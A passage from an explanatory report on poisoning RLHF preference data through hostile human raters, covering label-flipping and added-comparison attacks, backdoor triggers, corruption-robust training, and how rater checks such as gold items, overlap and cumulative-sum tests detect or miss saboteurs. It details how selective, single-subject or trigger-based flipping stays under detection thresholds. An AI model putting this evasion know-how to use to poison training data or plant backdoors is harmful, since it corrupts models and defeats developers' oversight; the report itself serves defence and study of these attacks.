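The paper also gives conditions under which no attack with a given number of flips can succeed. A developer could in principle set that number to the most labels any one rater supplies, but would have to guess the attacker's target and rely on the paper's simplified model. In a real language model, the features change during training, so the shift from each flip changes too.

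### Adding comparisons instead of flipping them

Nika and colleagues analysed an attacker who adds new comparisons to an honest dataset. Yang, Xu and Lai cite this work as showing that the number added must grow in proportion to the dataset. The theorems are weaker than that. They prove that a number growing in proportion to the dataset is enough for the attack to succeed, which leaves open whether fewer would do. The minimum they prove for DPO has the form

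```
comparisons added ≥ C - n
```

where n is the size of the honest dataset and C depends on how far the target is from the starting model. For a large dataset, the right-hand side is negative and the bound rules nothing out. In the best case for the attacker, honest training already leads to the target and no additions are needed.

The analysis assumes that rewards or the language model's answer probabilities depend on fixed features, as in log-linear DPO. It also assumes that the attacker knows the training set-up and can construct a comparison with any combination of features. The attacks in the proofs consist of many identical comparisons, so removing duplicates would catch them, although a real attacker could vary the wording.

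The same mathematics helps explain how a backdoor could need only a fixed number of added comparisons. The number that Nika and colleagues prove sufficient for DPO depends on the honest data's gradient at the target model. If the target differs from the honestly trained model only in how it responds to a secret word, the honest comparisons contribute nothing to that gradient, however many there are. Only a penalty for moving away from the starting model remains, and it doesn't grow with the dataset. An attacker who could construct comparisons that isolate the word's effect would therefore need about the same number in a large dataset as in a small one.

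### Getting the same effect from fewer flips

An attacker who can choose freely among existing comparisons may also be able to get the same result with fewer flips. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* relies on the fact that labels affect a reward model with fixed features only through weighted totals, one for each feature. When there are far more comparisons than features, many patterns of flips give the same totals, and the attacker can pick the one with the fewest flips. In tests on artificial data, this reduced the number of flips once there were about five times as many comparisons as features.

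The researchers applied their method to the attack that makes models write longer answers, which normally flips 5% of the labels. On Anthropic's 160,800 comparisons, that is about 8,040 flips, or 80 days' work. The method reduced the number of flips by 20% to 30%, which cut the work to between 56 and 64 days. It also weakened the attack. One model's answers became only 27% longer, compared with 55% under the original attack. The method reduced flips by 8% to 13% on a dataset of 73,907 comparisons, and did not reduce them on a third dataset, which had fewer training comparisons than features.

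A rater would struggle to use this method because it requires access to the whole labelled dataset and the reward model's features, and the labels it selects to flip could belong to any rater. The theory also lets the attacker set the probability of each label, while a rater can only choose one answer or the other. The method is mainly useful for defence, as it describes how far someone who labels k comparisons could move the reward model in the worst case. That can be much further than you would expect from the number of flipped labels.

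### Guarantees for a corrupted share

Other researchers have designed training methods that provably limit the damage. In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024) let an attacker inspect the whole dataset and then change a share ε of it in any way, altering answers as well as labels. Their method fits a reward model, sets aside the share ε of comparisons that fit it worst, refits the model to the rest and repeats. The more general version then looks for the behaviour that does best under the least favourable reward model consistent with the data.

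The protection this gives depends on coverage, meaning how thoroughly the honest comparisons represent the behaviour that matters. With the best coverage, the limit on lost performance is roughly proportional to the corrupted share, ε, so cutting ε from 5% to 0.5% lowers the limit nearly tenfold. Under two weaker conditions, the limit grows with the square root or the fourth root of ε, and the same cut lowers it by a factor of only 3.2 or 1.8. Collecting more data doesn't remove this loss if the corrupted share stays the same.

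The guarantees apply to the special method, not to ordinary RLHF. They also assume that rewards depend linearly on known features and that the developer knows ε. A secret trigger would break the strongest guarantee, because honest comparisons never contain the trigger word and so provide no coverage of it.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO*, developed a version of DPO that gives each comparison its own error term. A penalty keeps most of these terms at zero, so the method mainly discounts labels that strongly contradict the rest of what it has learned. They prove that the method's error shrinks with more data at the best rate known for clean data. The method is best suited to a small number of obvious errors, such as those of a rater who always picks the worst answer.

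A more careful rater could flip labels without making any of them obviously suspicious. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) analyses another method that gives suspicious labels less weight. The method can undo the flips when they all fall on clear-cut comparisons. But it can fail if the attacker chooses a different set of preferences and flips the labels on exactly the comparisons where that set disagrees with the honest one. The remaining honest labels are then the ones on which both sets agree, so every label fits the attacker's preferences, apart from ordinary noise. The method can therefore learn those preferences even though most of the labels are honest. One rater could do this only by controlling nearly all the disputed comparisons, which is far more plausible on a subject with five specialists than across a whole dataset.

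## How ratings are checked after onboarding

A hostile rater can flip labels only until someone notices. Project managers see the ratings before training starts, but they rarely know which answer is right, because developers pay raters to supply labels the developers don't have. Most checks therefore compare a rater's label with something else, such as the obvious answer to an easy item or another person's opinion.

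The most detailed public accounts of these checks are in papers that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta published between 2019 and 2023. The evidence for 2025 and 2026 is mainly dataset papers, often from projects much smaller than an AI lab's, along with leaked instructions and data companies' own statements.

### Entry tests

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained OpenAI models to summarise Reddit posts. New raters began with paid practice on a shared set of comparisons. They immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen, and why, for some of these comparisons. The researchers kept the raters who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers' choices often enough.

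Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022) tested whether candidates to rate for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, agreed with researchers about which texts were sensitive and how to rank answers, with a cutoff of roughly 75% agreement on each. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate requests and listed the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. Meta's raters had to pass four tests, according to *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023). *PLLuM* (2025), which describes a family of Polish language models, reports selecting outside raters with a test of sample tasks.

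These tests can't screen out a rater who waits until after them to begin sabotage. They may also do little to make raters more consistent. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group from the same suppliers without screening them, and its members agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened raters. The two groups may have judged material of different difficulty, so the gap doesn't prove that screening was useless.

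### Gold items

Managers can mix gold items, which are tasks with known answers, into a rater's regular work. Software compares the rater's answers with the known ones, and managers discard work from raters who fail too many of these checks.

Projects differ in how strictly they treat raters who fail checks. *Reward Lightning* (2026), which collected preferences between AI-generated videos, hid test pairs in 5% of the work and discarded the data of anyone who failed. *PlaylistEval* (2026) used trivial questions for 10% of its items and also discarded the data of anyone who failed. In *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), each bundle of 30 posts about well-being contained three items that told participants which label to select, and the researchers excluded people who failed two of the three.

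*CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) describes a project that included five check questions in each batch of 40 questions about tweets. One specified the answer to give. Two repeated earlier questions to see whether raters would answer the same way, and two used tweets on which the researchers expected everyone to agree. The researchers threw out any batch with two or more failed checks, which removed 12% of the data.

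Gold items should catch someone who clicks at random, and probably also a saboteur who always picks the worst answer, provided the saboteur can't tell which items are tests. If an item names the label to select, anyone who reads it can tell it is a test. Raters who compare notes can also learn to recognise a small set of gold items.

Selective attacks are much harder to catch with gold items. These items need answers that no honest person would dispute, so they mostly test easy pairs. A rater who flips labels only on close pairs, or only on one obscure subject, can answer them all correctly. A rater planting a backdoor has no reason to answer them incorrectly, because they won't contain the trigger.

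Gold items can also miss bad raters if they all have the same expected answer. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026) included ten items very likely to be inappropriate in every set of 50, and accepted a language's raters if they marked more than 95% of these items as inappropriate. A rater who marked everything as inappropriate would pass this check.

### Overlap

Overlap, or giving the same item to several raters, lets managers check ratings without knowing the answer in advance, but it multiplies the cost. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected only one label per comparison so that they could label as many as possible, but they drew 10% to 20% of each rater's questions from a shared pool. Ouyang and colleagues also had a single contractor label most comparisons, citing cost. Their contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, and the researchers split each ranking into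 pairs, so one hostile ranking of nine answers would have produced 36 corrupted comparisons.

Having more raters label the same item improves the labels. When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority vote of three raters, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%.

In recent dataset papers, disagreement between raters usually leads to review or removal of the item rather than action against a rater. *Scalable multilingual PII annotation for responsible AI in LLMs* (2025), a project that marked personal information in text, gave each task to at least two people and sent it to an arbiter if their agreement was below 85%. *Omni-Reward* (2025) dropped 15% of its samples because the raters could not reach a consensus. Rules like these clean up the data but leave a bad rater in place. Where unresolved disputes remove an item, a hostile rater can also get rid of honest labels just by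 disagreeing with them.

The amount of agreement can also look better than it is. If most items have the same correct answer, two people who barely read them will still agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

```
kappa = (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement)
```

Kappa is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. In *IF-RewardBench* (2026), pairs of annotators judged whether answers had followed instructions. They agreed 92% of the time, but kappa was only 0.67, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 76% agreement.

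When few items are labeled by more than one person, there may be too little data to judge any one annotator. *Auto-Features* (2026), a project on descriptions of car features, used a language model to redo all 5,440 of its annotators' checks. The researchers had decided in advance to flag an annotator only if their work agreed poorly with both the model and other people. Too few items had a second human label, so the rule flagged nobody. The researchers then used agreement with the model alone and removed two of the 44 annotator accounts, both belonging to people who had misunderstood the task. One account was from a pilot session. The other's agreement with the model, measured by kappa, was 0.23, compared with 0.64 between humans.

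### Comparison with researchers' labels

Researchers can also rate some items themselves and see how often each rater agrees with their ratings. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) call expert checking the industry's standard method, but argue that it works poorly for preferences because careful people can legitimately prefer different answers.

Published agreement rates show how large the problem is. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) left quality control to Scale AI and measured agreement afterwards in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) also measured agreement only afterwards in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the paper behind Anthropic's widely used dataset. *TaP* (2025) provides a more recent figure from a test of human raters on 300 samples.

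| Project | Whose labels | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Raters and researchers, on two tasks | 44% and 38% |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Raters and researchers | 77% |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Researchers with each other | 73% |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Raters with each other | 72% |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | Screened raters with each other | 72.6% |
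| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | Raters and researchers | About 63% |
| *TaP*, 2025 | Raters with each other | Nearly 80% |

Random choice would give 25% agreement in the first row, where raters chose among four texts, and 50% when comparing two. The 77% comes from comparisons between summaries by a single model. Across all their training data, Stiennon and colleagues estimated that raters agreed with researchers 73% of the time. Touvron and colleagues reported reliability between 0.37 and 0.55, but these scores come from evaluations of finished models and are on a different scale from the percentages.

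Stiennon and colleagues disagreed with each other about a quarter of the time, even though they had designed the task. A rater who disagrees with them that often may therefore be doing nothing wrong.

Liu, Wang and colleagues use a simple model of rating that makes this clearer. If a share p of people prefer answer A, a careful rater chooses A with probability p, and a careless one chooses at random. Suppose an equally careful expert judges the same pair. The chance that the expert and the rater agree is

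```
careful rater                             p² + (1 - p)²
rater who clicks at random                0.5
rater who reverses every honest choice    2p(1 - p)
```

The last line extends their model to a saboteur. The table gives the results for clear and close pairs.

| Share of people who prefer A | Careful rater agrees | Random rater agrees | Saboteur agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90.5% | 50% | 9.5% |
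| 84% | 73% | 50% | 27% |
| 70% | 58% | 50% | 42% |
| 60% | 52% | 50% | 48% |

On close pairs, the expert can hardly tell the three raters apart. The second row matches the 73% rate at which researchers agreed with each other in a 2020 project. At that rate, a saboteur who flips every label is easy to spot, but one who flips a tenth of them agrees with the expert about 68% of the time. That would not have looked unusual in the 2020 project, where agreement ranged from about 65% for the weakest raters on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the best raters on the easiest.

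Liu, Wang and colleagues propose checking whether each rater's choices are consistent with one another. An honest person with unusual tastes should pass this test more easily than someone who clicks at random. But a saboteur who always chooses the worst answer is also perfectly consistent. The method addresses fatigue and lack of effort, and the paper does not assume that raters mean harm.

Discussion can settle many disagreements. Stiennon and colleagues agreed with each other in about 95% of the comparisons they had discussed. But raters may also change their answers under pressure. A rater for Google's contractor GlobalLogic told Varsha Bansal of the Guardian that when two raters disagreed in its consensus meetings, the more domineering one bullied the other into changing their answers (article reproduced in full in Casilli (2025), *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned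 in It)*). A forceful saboteur could use such a meeting to corrupt an honest rater's label as well as their own.

Stiennon and colleagues also looked for signs that raters' standards were shifting over time. Most batches included comparisons between summaries from the same early model and summaries written by Reddit users. The researchers tracked how often raters preferred one source to the other, and the figure stayed roughly constant. One rater turning hostile would barely affect this average, but a manager could calculate the same figure for each rater.

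### Senior reviewers and who checks them

A senior reviewer can judge work that has neither a stored answer nor a second label to compare it with. For *Aegis2.0* (2025), a dataset of safety judgements, project leads rechecked at least 15 randomly chosen items out of every 100, two or three times a week. They sent each annotator corrections with a short explanation. In the project on personal information, a quality team reviewed 10% to 15% of the work and used the results to score each annotator.

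Because items are selected for review at random, raters can't limit their honest work to the items that will be reviewed. But at these rates, most items get no review, and a reviewer who sees a single flipped label on two responses of similar quality could easily mistake it for a difference of opinion. The reviewer has to look at many of a rater's labels together to notice that the rater always flips them on one subject.

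Feedback helps honest raters improve, but hostile raters also learn from it what reviewers notice. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) describes an OpenAI project in which a second rater often gave detailed comments on the first rater's work, and the first could respond.

A document that Cox obtained tells contractors who reviewed other people's work for OpenAI in 2026 how to spot raters who use AI. They are to look for a pattern across a rater's work rather than rely on a single clue. The signs include repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and very fast work. Reviewers are not to tell raters why they suspect them, because raters who know the signs can hide them more easily. They may not use AI detectors, which the document calls unreliable, or use AI themselves, even to translate or correct their grammar. Contractors also post doubtful examples in Slack channels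 and ask each other whether they are AI, and one told Cox that the answer was usually yes.

Keeping the reasons secret makes sense if some raters are cheating, but it leaves a wrongly suspected rater with little to respond to. Cox gives no figure for how often the reviewers are wrong.

Reviewers also need to be checked, especially if a dishonest rater can be promoted to reviewer, as one worker at Outlier said he had been. The project on personal information put quality managers above its quality team. Managers could also test reviewers as they test raters, by giving them work with deliberate mistakes and seeing which mistakes they catch.

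### Timing and activity monitoring

Stiennon and colleagues set a minimum speed for new raters, but current monitoring can be far more detailed. The Mercor workers interviewed in 凤凰网's article had to install a program called Insightful, which records their working time to the second and monitors what they do on their computers. If they don't type for a few minutes, it shows a prompt to check that they are still working, and they can lose pay for time it classes as unproductive. Data companies say they need such software to record hours accurately and stop people from using AI.

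Managers can compare the time a rater spends on a task with the expected time. Unusually fast work may mean that the rater has not read the answers, but a saboteur can evade this check by waiting a few minutes before choosing the worse answer.

The records can also be wrong when the rater is honest. A television writer whom the article calls Chris turned Insightful off while he read instructions, to appear faster. When he ran over the limit, he stopped the timer and finished the task unpaid. Mercor's records would then understate how long his careful work took.

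### Written justifications

A written explanation takes more work to fake than a label and gives a reviewer something to read. Before comparing two summaries, Stiennon's raters wrote down what they understood from each one without seeing the original post. This was mainly meant to reveal ambiguity, but it also left evidence that they had read the summaries. The project behind *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) collected written reasons for 28% of its annotations. It also used attention tests and audits, and removed more than 350 raters, some on suspicion of using AI.

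Reviewers can check whether a rater's reason fits the label and the answers, but not whether the rater believes it. A rater who wants the worse answer to win can usually find something good to say about it. Even honest explanations are weak evidence, since most of the online workers in Wu's experiment raised no objection when he asked them to justify choices they had not made.

Bai and colleagues spot-checked raters' conversations with the model instead of their labels, guessing that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations would also be good judges. They assessed only the most prolific workers, roughly 20 people who had produced about 80% of the data. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports 115 raters in the dataset, which suggests that most were not assessed this way.

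This approach would not have caught a saboteur who wrote well. The 20 busiest workers each supplied about 4% of the data on average, close to the 5% that gave Rando and Tramèr's chatbot a backdoor. Bai and colleagues later measured only 63% agreement with researchers, which also gives little reason to think good writing guarantees good labels.

### When a chatbot does the rating

Attention checks work only if raters who aren't reading fail them. A rater who pastes the task into a chatbot can pass without reading it, because the chatbot reads every item and follows instructions to select a particular label. Written justifications have the same weakness, since a chatbot can write those too.

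*Whose Assessment of Distress?* prohibited participants from using AI, blocked AI agents that run in a web browser, flagged participants who selected and copied text, and excluded flagged annotations. It acknowledged that no procedure can completely prevent people from using AI. For example, someone could still photograph the screen with a phone.

Checking raters by comparing their answers on the same items may reward them for using a chatbot. In *TaP*, human raters agreed with each other nearly 80% of the time, language models agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, and the closest match between a human and a model was 90.33%. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) had 468 online workers assess chatbot answers, with attention checks included. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the average worker scored 0.32 against the mean of the others, while OpenAI's o3 model scored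 0.58 against the human mean. When the researchers reviewed cases where the humans and the model disagreed, the researchers tended to side with the model.

If managers rank raters by agreement, a person who secretly uses a good chatbot may rank above one who thinks for themselves. This mistake would be even more likely in a project that uses a language model as its standard, as *Auto-Features* did.

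Much of the enforcement that contractors describe targets AI use. One of Cox's sources called it "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP". Checks for AI use would miss a saboteur who reads both answers and picks the worse one, because that leaves none of the usual signs of AI.

Some raters already know how to hide these signs. A retail expert in 凤凰网's article had to write questions that would stump a chatbot. Her time limit fell from eight hours per task to five, then to three and a half. She switched off Insightful and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to make her question harder. She then had another chatbot check whether the question sounded like AI and rewrite it if it did.

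### Removing raters and their past work

Catching a bad rater protects the model only if the developer also deals with the labels that rater already supplied. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, had crowdworkers judge people's messages to a chatbot. They mixed in one conversation with known answers and deleted all the judgments of workers who failed it. *CrowdWorkSheets* describes a milder rule that deletes only the failed batch, which could leave bad labels from a rater who has turned hostile in earlier batches that passed. *Auto-Features* replaced its two bad annotators' 30 records with the language model's labels, which kept the dataset complete.

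Stiennon and colleagues dismissed their worst raters, but found that leaving out the labels of raters with low agreement didn't improve the reward model. That makes sense if those raters were just less accurate, since noisy labels still contain information. The finding would be a poor reason to keep a saboteur's labels, but a manager who sees only a low agreement rate may not know whether the rater is inaccurate or malicious.

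Touvron and colleagues filtered out comparisons rather than raters. Their safety data included a judgement of whether each answer was safe, and they excluded every comparison in which the rater had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one. This would have removed many of the flips in Rando and Tramèr's experiment. But a hostile rater who also supplies the safety judgement can get around the filter by marking both answers unsafe. This would not have stood out, since 35% of the safety comparisons had both answers marked unsafe.

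Mercor told Cox that it invests heavily in detecting AI use, but its statement about removing offenders doesn't cover the work they have already delivered. A company can delete that work only if it has recorded who supplied each label, and deleting the labels from the dataset is not enough if a model has already been trained on them.

### Pressure and unclear standards

Poor working conditions make these checks less reliable because they lead to more honest mistakes, which makes sabotage harder to detect. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* combines 15 interviews with a 2025 survey of 160 data workers in the United States. More than half of the respondents who were given an estimated time per task felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87% of all respondents said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. The report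 also lists unclear evaluation metrics among complaints about lack of control over the work.

Google's raters told Bansal similar things. One said her time limit for reading, fact-checking and rating about 500 words, and sometimes more, fell from 30 minutes to 15. Another said the guidelines changed too quickly for anyone to apply them consistently. A third, Rebecca Jackson-Artis, was first told that quality mattered more than speed, but two months later a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done".

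Changing guidelines make it harder for auditors to identify malicious raters. Two people who rate the same item under different versions of the rules may disagree even though both followed their instructions. A rater whose labels suddenly change may have turned hostile, or may just have read the new guidelines before everyone else. In December 2024, Google told contractors working on Gemini to stop skipping prompts outside their expertise, and instead to rate the parts they understood and add a note. Auditors should therefore expect more errors on specialist subjects, where a single rater's labels already have more influence.

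Google says that its suppliers' raters provide one of many measures of how well its systems work, and that their ratings do not directly affect its algorithms or models. If so, a dishonest rating would distort that measure but would not directly train the model.

### What laboratories do not disclose

*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveyed public documents on six model families: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen. The documents mostly made clear how raters gave their preferences. They contained much less information about how companies select and train raters, choose prompts or filter the data, and the most recent ones often did not describe the collection of human feedback.

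For the leading models of 2026, outsiders don't know how many comparisons get a second rating, how often raters fail gold items, or how many raters the companies remove. They also don't know whether a single person still normally labels each comparison, as at OpenAI in 2022. The companies may have much better checks than the public record suggests.

AI companies have a good reason to keep some details of their checks secret, since a hostile rater who knew the detection thresholds could stay just below them. That reason is weaker for overall agreement rates, which OpenAI and Anthropic both published in 2022.

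## How long a rater who turns can go unnoticed

A trial period tests whether someone can do the work, and most people who plan to sabotage the work can do it. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a rating project. Of these, 690 are competent and honest, 300 are careless, and 10 are competent but intend to flip labels after the trial. Competent applicants pass 80% of the time, whatever their intentions, and careless ones pass 20%.

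| Kind of applicant | Applicants | Hired | Share of applicants | Share of those hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and honest | 690 | 552 | 69% | 89% |
| Careless | 300 | 60 | 30% | 9.7% |
| Saboteurs | 10 | 8 | 1.0% | 1.3% |

The trial cuts the share of careless raters by about two thirds, but the saboteurs' share rises slightly because the trial mostly removes other people. Even a trial that rejected every careless applicant and nobody else would raise the saboteurs' share to 1.4%. The table also leaves out people who join in good faith and turn malicious later. Only checks after the trial can find these people or the saboteurs who pass it.

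### If checks were never wrong

Suppose managers check a share g of a rater's tasks, chosen at random, the rater flips a share q of labels, and a single checked flip is enough to expose them. Then

```
chance of escaping n tasks = (1 - g × q)^n
```

If checks cover 5% of tasks and a rater flips 20% of labels, each task has a 1% chance of exposing them. The checks catch 87% of such raters within 200 tasks, or two days' work at 100 comparisons a day. If raters flip only 1% of labels, it takes about 6,000 tasks, or 60 days, to catch 95% of them.

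But a rater who flips labels slowly does no more damage than one who flips them quickly. Each flipped label has a 5% chance of being in the checked sample, so on average the rater is caught on the twentieth flip, whether that comes after 100 tasks or 2,000. A lone rater would have about one chance in 50,000 of flipping 212 labels, the number that corrupted Rando and Tramèr's reward model, without being detected.

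### When honest raters also fail checks

Managers can't dismiss people for one wrong answer, because honest raters get some wrong too. Suppose honest raters miss 25% of gold items, which is close to how often OpenAI's researchers disagreed with each other in 2020. A rater of the same ability who flips 20% of labels at random will miss

```
0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 75% = 35%
```

The second term is 75% because flipping a label makes it wrong where the rater would have been right, and right where they would have been wrong.

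Telling a 35% miss rate from a 25% one takes about 175 checks, if managers accept a 5% chance of accusing an honest rater and want a 90% chance of catching a dishonest one. With 5% of tasks checked, that is 3,500 tasks, and the rater has flipped 700 labels by then. The same calculation for other rates gives:

| Share of labels flipped | Miss rate on gold items | Checks needed | Tasks completed | Labels flipped by then |
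|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 30 | 600 | 300 |
| 20% | 35% | 175 | 3,500 | 700 |
| 10% | 30% | 680 | 13,500 | 1,350 |
| 5% | 27.5% | 2,600 | 53,000 | 2,600 |
| 1% | 25.5% | 65,000 | 1.3 million | 13,000 |

In this case, halving the rate at which a rater flips labels roughly quadruples the number of checks managers need to be confident, so the rater flips about twice as many labels before they reach that point. At a flip rate of 1%, reaching it would take 1.3 million tasks, or about 35 years' work at 100 a day. The size of the project still limits how many labels the rater can flip, and someone who flips 5% of their own labels can't corrupt 5% of a dataset unless they label all of it.

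Liu, Wang and colleagues found numbers of the same order when they used real preference data to estimate how many labels an expert would have to inspect to tell a fully careful rater from one who sometimes clicks at random. On three of four datasets the answer was between 100 and 500, even optimistically assuming that the expert knows what share of people prefer each answer. On the fourth, where most pairs were clear-cut, it was much lower. If a rater labels 1,000 comparisons a week and the company assesses everyone weekly, experts would have to inspect a few hundred of each rater's labels. A company that could afford this might as well have the experts do the labelling, but it would then need a way to assess the experts.

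Easier gold items greatly reduce the number of checks needed to notice a rater who turns. If honest raters miss only 5% of these items, a rater who flips a fifth of their labels misses 23%, and 25 checks are enough. This advantage disappears if the rater flips only close pairs, which easy gold items don't test.

False alarms are also a problem when saboteurs are rare. Among the 620 people hired in the example, a test with these error rates would flag about 7 of the 8 saboteurs if each flipped 20% of labels. It would also flag about 28 of the 552 competent, honest raters. A manager who dismissed everyone flagged would dismiss mostly good workers, but waiting for more evidence would give the saboteurs more time to flip labels.

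### A good record as cover

The rater considered so far was dishonest from the first checked task. A rater who turns dishonest later has already built up an honest record, so a manager who looks at the average over the whole record will be slow to see the change.

Appen's *Test Question Best Practices*, a help page from a data company, describes test questions that raters answer before they enter a job and while they work on it. The customer sets an accuracy threshold, and raters who fall below it can't continue the job. Suppose a project sets the threshold at 70% and calculates accuracy over a rater's whole history. A rater completes 20,000 tasks honestly, with 75% accuracy on the test questions, then starts flipping 20% of labels. Their accuracy on new test questions drops to 65%, but their overall accuracy stays above 70% for another 20,000 tasks. By then they have flipped 4,000 labels.

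Jung, Park and Lease (2014), in *Predicting Next Label Quality*, use two invented workers to illustrate how an average can hide changes in accuracy. Each gets five out of ten items right, but Alice alternates between right and wrong answers, while Bob gets five of his first six wrong and his last four right. A manager would want to treat them differently, and would worry even more about a worker with Bob's record in reverse, who gets the first four right and then five of the last six wrong.

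One remedy is to look only at recent checks. The manager then has to choose how many, and a short window gives noisy results while a long one reacts slowly. A cumulative-sum test avoids this choice. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for inspecting factory output. For a rater expected to go from missing 25% of gold items to missing 35%, the test keeps a running total S:

```
new S = max(0, old S + score)

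score for a missed item  = log(0.35 / 0.25) = +0.34
score for a correct item = log(0.65 / 0.75) = -0.14
```

Each score measures how much more likely that result is from a rater who has turned than from an honest one. While the rater is honest, the scores average slightly below zero, so S keeps falling back to zero. It can't go any lower, so a long honest record can't offset bad results later. After the rater turns, S rises by about 0.025 per check on average.

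If the manager investigates when S passes 4.2, an honest rater sets off a false alarm roughly once in 70,000 tasks. A rater who has turned sets off the alarm after about 140 checks on average. By then the rater has done about 2,800 tasks since turning and flipped about 560 labels, far fewer than the 4,000 that went undetected with the lifetime average. The delay is about the same whether the rater turned after a week or after a year. But it still allows 28 days of sabotage, and smaller changes take longer to detect.

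Repeating items from the trial period might reveal a change sooner, because a saboteur who labelled them honestly then would contradict those labels by flipping them now. The consistency check that Liu, Wang and colleagues proposed, in which raters label some comparisons twice, misses a saboteur who flips both copies. Suppose honest raters repeat their choice 90% of the time. A rater who has begun to flip 20% of labels would repeat it 74% of the time, and about 45 repeats would be enough to tell them apart, compared with 175 gold items. Repeats also don't require an expert to know the right answer. However, a rater who remembers an old item can answer it as before.

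### Sabotage on one subject

The cumulative-sum test assumes that flips are spread across all of a rater's work. If a rater instead flips every label on one subject that makes up 1% of their tasks, and labels everything else honestly, their overall miss rate rises only from 25% to 25.5%.

On the subject itself, the rater's rate of disagreement with the checkers rises from 25% to 75%, and nine checks are enough to see the difference. But if managers check 5% of tasks at random, they need an average of 18,000 tasks to collect nine checks on that subject, and by then the rater has flipped about 180 labels. The managers also have to analyse each subject separately. With a hundred subjects and a 5% false alarm rate on each, an honest rater would look suspicious on about five of them by chance.

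Managers can do better by checking riskier subjects more often. If they check half the tasks on that one subject and 5% of the rest, nine checks take only 1,800 tasks and 18 flips, a tenth of the damage. The share of all tasks checked rises only from 5% to about 5.5%. But managers have to guess which subject to check more. Reasonable candidates are subjects where a wrong answer could hurt someone and those with only a few qualified raters, where honest labels are least likely to outvote a saboteur.

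Gold items can't expose a rater who is planting a backdoor, because none of them contains the trigger. Managers would have to recheck the rater's work instead, and random rechecking would seldom turn up a triggered comparison. If 2% of a rater's tasks contain the trigger and managers recheck 5% of the tasks, they will see, on average, one triggered comparison for every 1,000 tasks the rater completes.

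Here too, reviewers could first check the comparisons most likely to contain a backdoor, such as those in which the rater chose an answer that a safety classifier marks as harmful, or those whose prompts contain an odd word that one rater uses far more than anyone else. This would work well against a trigger like "SUDO" but poorly against one made of common words. Some random checks would still be necessary, because a rater who learned what reviewers look for could avoid it.

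### Whether honest raters stay the same

All these tests for change work best if honest raters are steady. The largest study of long-term work, *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016), suggests that most are. It examined about nine million labels, descriptions and answers about images that workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk produced over three to nine months. Among people who completed at least 100 tasks, accuracy changed by only about three percentage points on average between start and finish. A worker's average on their first five tasks predicted their quality in the last tenth of their work with an average error of 3.4%.

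Hata and colleagues concluded that a company could use fewer gold items for workers it had found to be good. That is a reasonable way to save money if ability is the only concern, but it gives a saboteur a reason to behave well at first. If managers cut checks from 5% to 1% of tasks for proven raters, the 175 checks in the earlier example would take 17,500 tasks instead of 3,500, and the rater would flip 3,500 labels over those tasks. The study can't show how often raters turn hostile, because a rare saboteur would hardly affect its averages.

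Workers' accuracy is less steady in other records. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *A Dataset for the Validation of Truth Inference Algorithms*, released six million labels collected over about six months from about 2,400 workers at the Chinese company NetEase. A worker's accuracy on one set of tasks sometimes differed from their overall accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. Some of this must come from the tasks, which required different skills, such as comparing gestures or faces. A manager who saw such a drop could easily mistake a hard batch for a sign that the worker had turned malicious.

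Accuracy can also change within one sitting. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) uses records of people who each labelled 200 images, with ten attention checks mixed in. One person passed eight of the ten checks and was nearly perfect for most of the session, but declined in the second half and then partly recovered. Yin and Chen, in *Predicting Crowd Work Quality under Monetary Interventions*, attribute changes within a session to learning, boredom and changes in pay. A cumulative-sum test would not distinguish a tired rater from a hostile one, so an alarm is a reason to review a rater's labels before deciding whether to dismiss the rater.

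Several methods try to follow a rater's accuracy as it changes. Jung, Park and Lease assume that each worker has a hidden state which depends partly on its previous value:

```
x_now = c + φ × x_before + noise
chance that the next label is correct = sigmoid(x_now)
```

A positive φ means good and bad spells tend to last, while a negative one means the worker tends to alternate, like Alice. The researchers fitted the model to 63 workers who had judged whether web pages were relevant to a search, and report that it was better than running accuracy at predicting whether a worker's next label would be correct.

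That method needs the right answer to every item it learns from. Jung and Lease (2015), in *Modeling Temporal Crowd Work Quality with Limited Supervision*, tested how best to use a small supply of gold items. With fewer than 25 per worker, spreading them out tended to give better predictions than using them all at the start. The 49 workers were ordinary people whose accuracy drifted. The case for spreading gold items out is stronger for raters who start honest and later turn malicious, because items used up during the honest period can't detect the later sabotage.

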